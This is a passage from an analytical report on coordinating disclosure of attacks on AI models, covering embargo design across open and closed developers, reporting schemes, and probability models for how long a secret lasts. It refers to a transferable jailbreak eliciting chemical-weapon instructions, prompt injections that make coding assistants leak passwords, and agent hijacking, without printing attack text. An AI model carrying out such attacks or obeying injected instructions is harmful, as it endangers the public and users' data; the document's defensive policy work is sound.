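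Developers of open projects can also keep secrets. Competing companies and volunteers have shared unpublished Linux flaws on the linux-distros list for years, under rules that apply to every member. An AI equivalent could admit developers that accept a short embargo and remove those that leak. Developers of open-weight models can still keep a flaw secret until the embargo ends, but their fixes may reach users more slowly, because a downloaded model may have no update system, while Linux machines are often set up to install the updates distributors send.

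DeepSeek's part in VU#667211 slightly strengthens the case for telling Chinese developers about attacks under embargo. It alone replied publicly, and nobody has reported a leak, though the jailbreaks were so minor that it had little to gain from leaking them. Mistral AI and Meta did not reply publicly, so being based in the West did not guarantee a better response.

Excluding a developer from an embargo is also risky. If Alibaba doesn't know about the embargo, it might discover the same attack, fix it and publish a description a week before everyone else is ready. Excluding Alibaba also doesn't stop attackers from using Qwen, since they can already download it.

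The kind of attack is therefore a better basis for deciding when to tell a developer than whether its models are open or closed. For a prompt injection or a flaw in serving software, CERT/CC should tell every affected developer early enough to prepare a fix. For the student's jailbreak, it could tell the closed developers first. It could later give DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral AI only as much of the prompt as they need to protect the services they run themselves, and early enough to do so. If the student had developed the attack on Qwen, CERT/CC would have a reason to involve Alibaba sooner, because Alibaba's engineers could help explain why the attack works.

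### What do open developers offer finders?

*Building Trust*, a 2024 paper by Red Hat staff (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues), reports that many people who give models away have no reporting process, or one that outsiders can't see. Hugging Face had a button for reporting a model, but pressing it automatically opened a public discussion, so anyone who used it to report a new attack would have published the attack.

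They proposed separate procedures for security flaws and for what they called safety hazards. A finder would report a security flaw confidentially to the model's developer, which would investigate under a public policy and obtain a CVE number. If the developer refused, the finder could take the case to the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue. Their definition of a security flaw includes output that could cause widespread damage and is not generally available to the public, so the student's jailbreak might qualify.

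Safety hazards are unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose, such as biased decisions. A neutral committee would give each confirmed hazard a tracking number, and a panel would settle disputes between finders and developers. Accepted hazards would go into a public database with a machine-readable notice, so users could see whether their use of the model was affected. These notices would have been more useful to customers than the list of statuses in VU#667211.

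The proposal also lets developers state in advance what they won't fix, for example "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." Such a statement is honest and helps a company choose a model, but a developer could use it to turn away every report. Sidhpurwala and colleagues wrote their procedure for one finder and one developer, with no step for finding other developers with the same weakness or agreeing on a date with them.

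Red Hat has since helped draft a broader scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that NVIDIA and other companies formed in July 2026 to promote open AI tools for defence. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and NVIDIA also worked on the draft. They used NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as an example. SAFE would collect reports of AI security incidents and near misses, promptly notify affected organisations, and publish lessons and tests. Its rules would apply to both open and closed systems.

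SAFE is mainly a way to learn from incidents. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report incidents such as an AI system breaking into someone else's computers or exposing confidential information. A student with an unpublished jailbreak has no incident to report, though the draft invites independent researchers to take part. SAFE would also admit government agencies as "non-controlling observers", which could worry members that don't want officials to see an unfixed flaw. In September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

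Individual developers' plans are no more specific about outside reports. Tse and colleagues recommend monitoring released models through any available feedback channels, and watching for misuse of similar closed models as a clue to what people may be doing with downloaded ones. They also favour shared early-warning systems, but don't explain how several developers would handle one private report.

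The existing groups also divide the industry in two. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were missing from the alliance's first list of members, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, and Engadget reports that Meta was missing too. All four belong to the FMF. Microsoft is in both groups and could carry a report between them, if the FMF's agreement allows it. Neither group has publicly run a case that included DeepSeek or Mistral AI, but CERT/CC has notified both companies.

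## How many developers should be told, and how long should the secret be kept?

A coordinator with a transferable attack could tell three developers, seven (as CERT/CC did with the two jailbreaks in VU#667211), or perhaps forty, which would include most makers of closed and open-weight models. Each extra developer can protect its own users but might leak the attack. Keeping the secret longer gives developers more time to finish a fix, but it also gives outsiders more time to find the attack. A simple formula shows how these effects trade off, but nobody has measured the rates in it for attacks on AI models.

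### The chance that a secret lasts

Suppose *n* developers know about an attack. Each has the same small chance *a* of leaking it on any given day, and there is a chance *b* that an outsider finds it that day. If these events are independent and any one of them ends the secret, the chance that the secret lasts *T* days is:

exp(−(*na* + *b*)*T*)

Here exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

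The figures below assume that *a* is 0.001, so each developer leaks once in 1,000 days on average, and that *b* is 0.005, so an outsider finds the attack once in 200 days on average. With three developers, the daily risk is 3 × 0.001 + 0.005 = 0.008. Over 90 days that adds up to 0.72, so the chance that the attack stays secret for the whole period is exp(−0.72), or about 49%.

| Developers told | 14 days | 45 days | 90 days |
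|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 70% | 49% |
| 7 | 85% | 58% | 34% |
| 40 | 53% | 13% | 2% |

In the group of three, most of the risk comes from outsiders. Leaving out one developer would raise the chance that the secret lasts 90 days only from 49% to 53%, so a coordinator who wants a safer embargo should shorten it. In the group of forty, about nine-tenths of the risk comes from leaks.

The assumed *b* implies a 36% chance of rediscovery within 90 days, which is somewhat high for software. Herr's team measured 20% for Android. AI tools have probably raised the rate since then, but duplicate reports can exaggerate it. CERT/CC has seen finders share a bug with others before reporting it, so that several people could claim a bounty. The rate also varies from flaw to flaw. In the mailing-list discussion that Stanley started, Greg Dahlman contrasted a flaw that somebody finds by running a small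 model on a Mac Mini with one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. The first should have a much higher *b*.

The assumed leak rate, *a*, looks too high, at least for well-run cases. If all 150 vendors in the DNS case had known the details for 14 weeks, and each had leaked at this rate, their chance of keeping the secret would have been about one in 2.4 million, yet they kept it. CERT/CC may have given the details to only some of them, but even 50 vendors would have had less than a 1% chance. One success doesn't establish a rate, but Manion's record of very few leaks at CERT/CC also suggests that *a* should be lower. If it were ten times lower, forty developers would have a 44% chance of lasting 90 days instead of 2%. The table is therefore more useful for comparing embargoes than for predicting the outcome of any one.

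### When does another developer help?

Suppose the coordinator wants as many users as possible to have a working fix on the agreed date. The developers already in the group have *U* users between them, and a newcomer has *u*. Assume for now that every developer will be ready on time and that a leak before the date ruins the embargo for everyone. Adding the newcomer helps if:

(*U* + *u*) · exp(−((*n* + 1)*a* + *b*)*T*) > *U* · exp(−(*na* + *b*)*T*)

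Dividing both sides by the right-hand side and rearranging leaves a short rule:

*u*/*U* > exp(*aT*) − 1

A shorter embargo can include smaller developers. A newcomer justifies its place in a 90-day embargo only if it has at least 9.4% as many users as the rest of the group. The threshold falls to 4.6% for 45 days and 1.4% for 14 days. If the group serves 500 million people, a newcomer needs about 47 million users to qualify for a 90-day embargo, but 7 million for a 14-day one.

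The rule does not depend on the rediscovery rate *b*, because outsiders are just as likely to find the attack whether or not the newcomer knows about it. Rediscovery is therefore a reason to shorten an embargo but not to keep anyone out of it. The size of the group matters only through *U*, because the benefit of adding a member has to outweigh the risk it adds for everyone already inside. If all developers had the same number of users, the best group would have 11 members for a 90-day embargo, 22 for 45 days and 71 for 14 days.

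The rule is harsh on small developers when the embargo is long. Their users may have no fix on the day every attacker learns of the flaw, and the coordinator will have chosen that outcome because those users are few.

### Developers that leak more, or leak together

Some developers leak more often than others. To account for this, a coordinator can replace *na* in the formula with the sum of the individual rates, and use a newcomer's own rate when deciding whether to include it. A developer that leaks five times as often as the others needs 57% as many users as the rest of the group to be worth including in a 90-day embargo, but only 7% for a 14-day embargo. A short embargo therefore also makes it easier to accept a careless member.

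Counting companies may be the wrong way to estimate the risk of a leak. Jericho points out that a couple dozen people at one company may see a single report, including developers, the security team, their managers, executives and lawyers. A company that limits a report to four engineers could be a smaller risk than a start-up that posts it in a channel for all its staff. For a project that writes its fixes in public, the estimated leak rate should be high however few people work on it.

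Leaks may also have a common cause. Some flaws attract reporters and rival researchers, which makes every participant more likely to let something slip, while nobody asks about other flaws. Suppose developers never leak half of all attacks and leak the other half at twice the usual rate. The average rate is still 0.001, but an embargo among forty developers has a 32% chance of lasting 90 days, compared with 2% when leaks are independent. For three developers, the chance hardly changes. Large embargoes may therefore hold more often than the simple formula predicts, and fail badly when they fail.

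The formula also spreads the risk of a leak evenly over the embargo, but real leaks often come near the end. Spectre and Meltdown came out six days early, LogoFAIL eight and Dirty Frag five, in each case partly because somebody had published a fix or an advisory. A shorter embargo doesn't remove this risk, because developers still have to prepare their releases. If each developer has an extra 2% chance of an accidental leak during that preparation, the threshold for a newcomer in a 14-day embargo rises from 1.4% to 3.5%.

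### Fixes that need more than 14 days

A short embargo doesn't help if nobody has a fix when it ends. Google Project Zero's tracker shows that by 3 November, vendors had closed 57 of the reports the team made in 2026, and six more were overdue. Of those 63 reports, 8 (13%) had a fix within 14 days, 29 (46%) within 45 days and 54 (86%) within 90 days. These shares are rough because 44 newer reports were still open, and they cover ordinary software rather than AI models.

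Multiplying them by the chance that the secret lasts gives the expected share of users who have a fix on the date, if every developer has the same number of users:

| Developers told | 14 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 32% | 42% |
| 7 | 11% | 27% | 29% |
| 40 | 7% | 6% | 1% |

How long to keep the secret depends on how many developers are told. A group of three should wait the full 90 days. A group of seven gains almost nothing from the second half of that period, and a group of forty does slightly better with 14 days than with 45, though it does badly with either. A coordinator that has to add many developers halfway through a case should therefore consider disclosing earlier than planned.

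Developers of closed models may do better than these figures suggest when a filter or an updated classifier is enough.

### What a leak costs, and who pays

So far, a leak on day 89 has counted as a total failure, but developers that have finished their fixes can release them as soon as the secret gets out. If half of all users already have a working fix by then, an eighth developer joining a 90-day embargo needs only about 2% as many users as the other seven combined to be worth including, instead of 9.4%. This assumption fits closed models well, because their developers can often install a fix during the embargo.

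There is some evidence that a short gap does limited damage. In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) recorded attacks on 63 software flaws and checked when Cisco released rules that let its customers detect and block them. A rule came before the first recorded attack for only 56% of the flaws, but the rules could have stopped 95% of the attack traffic, because most of it came after the relevant rule was available. The 95% figure depends on customers installing each rule immediately. The finding may not apply to the student's chemical-weapon jailbreak, where a single answer in the first hour could do the damage.

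For that jailbreak, the coordinator should choose developers by how much their models reveal rather than by their share of users. The people at risk are members of the public, and an attacker needs only one model that still answers. Fixing the four most popular models gains little if a fifth gives equally good instructions to anyone who asks. A small company whose model gives detailed instructions could therefore matter more than a large one whose model gives vague answers.

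When the user is the victim, silence does harm too, because people can't take precautions against an attack they haven't heard of. Let *q* be the chance that attackers already have the attack, and *w* the share of users who would protect themselves after a warning. If everyone stays silent, all users are exposed with probability *q*. If the finder publishes, every attacker soon knows the attack, but only the users who don't protect themselves, a share of 1 − *w*, are exposed. Until a fix arrives, publishing is better if *q* is greater than 1 − *w*.

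Suppose a prompt injection makes coding assistants leak passwords. If 30% of users would switch off the affected feature, the coordinator should stay silent until it is 70% sure that attackers have the method. If the developers could switch the feature off remotely for 95% of users, the coordinator could publish once it saw a 5% chance that attackers had the method. The calculation treats one attacker and a thousand as equally dangerous, so it favors publishing too early when only one careful group has the attack.

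### What economists and CERT/CC have modelled

In the readiness table, the time a developer needs for its fix does not depend on the deadline. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) assume that the deadline changes the vendor's behaviour. In their model, a planner acting in the public interest sets the period of secrecy, which affects both how fast the vendor produces a patch and how good the patch is. CERT/CC could then use its deadline to reduce the total harm.

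There is a hint of this effect in the tracker, where 15 of the 57 closed reports took between 70 and 90 days. Some of those vendors may have worked towards the deadline and might have finished sooner with an earlier one, though others were probably waiting for a scheduled update. If a 45-day deadline raised the share of fixes ready on day 45 from 46% to 60%, a group of seven would protect 35% of users, compared with an expected 29% under a 90-day deadline. The danger is that vendors would meet the earlier date with worse fixes, since hurried ones can be faulty, as Intel's first microcode updates and the first Log4j fix were.

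Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, asked how often disclosure would go well by chance. They considered six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users have the fix, the public learns of the flaw, somebody publishes a working attack, and attackers use it. Only 70 orders are possible because, for example, users can't install a fix that doesn't exist. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* sets out the calculation, which assumes that every event that could happen next is equally likely.

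At the start, the vendor may hear first, the public may hear first, or somebody may publish an attack, which makes the flaw public immediately. An unnoticed attack doesn't affect this race, so the vendor wins it one time in three. The fix must then beat the same two events, and so must its installation. This gives:

- 1/3, or 33%, for the vendor knowing before the public
- 1/9, or 11%, for a fix being ready before the public knows
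- 1/27, or 3.7%, for users having the fix before the public knows

Coordinators can compare their own results with these figures by calculating skill as (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), where 0 means no better than luck and 1 means success every time. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applies this formula to Microsoft, which had a fix ready before the public knew about the flaw in 2,610 of 2,694 cases between 2017 and 2020. That success rate of 97% gives a skill of 0.97.

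Pauley and colleagues got a much lower result for flaws from 40 vendors. Cisco had a rule ready before publication for 13% of them, barely above the 11% expected by chance. But Cisco was often outside the embargo, and this figure counts its rules as the fix, while the Microsoft figure counts the vendor's own patches. People connected with Cisco had discovered five of the eight flaws for which it had a rule in time. Many of the other rules followed within ten days of publication. If Cisco had received enough notice to release on publication day the rules it released within the next 30 days, the share of flaws with a rule in place before the first attack would have risen from just over half to 65%. This supports giving advance notice to companies that can block attacks on products they don't make. For example, Apache could have told firewall companies about Log4Shell before it became public.

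The chance figures are a weak standard, as CERT/CC's *Benchmarking CVD* acknowledges. Nobody can easily test whether the events would be equally likely without coordination, and they probably affect one another, since an attack is more likely once somebody has published the code for it. Most flaws are never attacked, so a vendor can appear skilful at staying ahead of attacks when there were none.

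The calculation also uses only the order of events, so it can't distinguish a 14-day embargo from a 90-day one. It covers a single vendor, though CERT/CC's *Benchmarking MPCVD* extends it to several by following each vendor's progress separately. A coordinator could use this method to judge a year's cases afterwards, but needs something like the survival formula to choose when an embargo should end.

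### Four ways to handle the same attack

Suppose an attack affects forty developers. The chances below use the assumed rates, except that *b* is three times higher in the design with early notice, because an announcement encourages people to look for the attack.

| Design | Who knows, and when | Chance the secret lasts | AI attack it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short embargo | All forty for 14 days | 53% | Prompt injection that developers can block with a filter or by restricting a tool |
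| Tiers | Seven for 45 days, the other 33 for the last 14 | 37% | A universal jailbreak that takes some companies much longer to fix |
| Early notice | All forty for 14 days, while the public knows only that a flaw exists | 46% | An attack on AI agents that customers can prepare for |
| Immediate publication | Everyone at once | None | An attack already in use, or one that users can stop themselves |

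#### One short embargo for all

A short embargo works best when many developers share a weakness and each can take useful action within days. Developers of AI agents have taken between one day and two weeks to fix some hijacking flaws, and a company that needs longer can switch off the affected tool in the meantime. With a threshold of 1.4%, the coordinator can include small companies and those with a poor reputation for secrecy, which also avoids arguments about who deserves to hear first.

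The design fails if most developers have nothing ready on day 14. They would then ask for an extension, and with forty developers, extending the embargo from 14 days to 45 lowers the chance that it holds from 53% to 13%. The coordinator should therefore rule out extensions in advance and ask each company at the start what it could restrict or withdraw if its fix is late.

#### Tiers told at different times

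When developers hear on different dates, the leak risk depends on how long each one holds the secret. If developer *i* has *t*ᵢ days' notice, the chance that the secret lasts is:

exp(−(*a*Σ*t*ᵢ + *bT*))

If seven developers get 45 days' notice and the other 33 get 14, they hold the secret for 777 developer-days in total, compared with 1,800 if all forty are told on the first day. This raises the chance that the secret lasts 45 days from 13% to 37%. In the newcomer rule, the newcomer's own notice period likewise replaces *T*. A developer told 14 days before the end therefore needs only 1.4% as many users as the others to meet the rule, even in a 90-day embargo.

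Telling developers in tiers suits an attack like the student's, where one company can add examples to an existing classifier and another has to build one. The company with the most work to do should be told first, and it may well be the smaller one. The main danger of tiers is that smaller companies are told too late, as in 2017, when the larger cloud companies heard months before their smaller rivals. A coordinator could reduce this danger by asking every developer beforehand how long it would need for each kind of fix, and by publishing the order in which developers were told after the case is over.

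A coordinator can also vary how much each group learns. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), which reports weaknesses in language models, gave the public cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary results, but reserved full transcripts for affected providers and peer reviewers.

A developer in the last tier could similarly receive test cases and a ready-made filter, but not the full prompt that the first tier needed to build them.

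#### Early notice without the details

Google Project Zero already gives early notice of this kind under its 2025 policy. Willis expected it to draw more attention to unfixed bugs but argued that it would not help attackers. The DNS case is less encouraging because the details came out after only 13 days. However, the vendors had also released a patch that people could study.

If the announcement triples the rediscovery rate, a secret shared among seven developers has a 73% chance of lasting 14 days, down from 85%. Its chance of lasting 90 days drops from 34% to 14%. Early notice therefore works best when given close to the publication date.

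How much a notice reveals depends on its wording. Attackers would learn almost nothing from "A jailbreak affects several chatbots", since everyone already assumes that such jailbreaks exist, but customers couldn't use it either. "A flaw affects assistants that read calendar invitations" would let a company disconnect its staff calendars, but attackers would also learn where to look. A notice is most useful when an attack affects agents with many business customers, because those customers can schedule engineers for the release date or require human approval for a few days without knowing how the attack works. Willis concedes that the policy brings unwelcome attention to vendors with nobody downstream. A developer whose model runs only on its own website is in that position, and its users would gain little from the notice.

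#### Immediate publication

Publishing at once makes sense when secrecy no longer protects anyone or when users can act without a fix. A malicious copy of an open-weight model is the clearest example, because anyone who has downloaded it can delete it. A prompt injection that criminals are already using is another, if users can switch off the feature it exploits.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) gives a more general reason to publish. The vulnerability is the flaw in the system, so hiding one attack doesn't stop somebody else from finding the flaw. This is true, but how much it matters depends on *b*. If an outsider would take five days on average to find the attack, a 14-day secret has a 6% chance of lasting even if nobody leaks it. If the average is 200 days, the chance is 93%. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which models a game between vendors, users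 and a hacker, reaches the compatible result that disclosing flaws through updates can be the best policy only when searching for new ones takes the hacker little effort.

Immediate publication suits jailbreaks that are minor variations on well-known tricks, since attackers already have plenty of those. But it doesn't save developers any work. Dahlman warned that dropping embargoes would interrupt engineers more often without producing fixes any sooner, and thought projects should interrupt them only for real emergencies.
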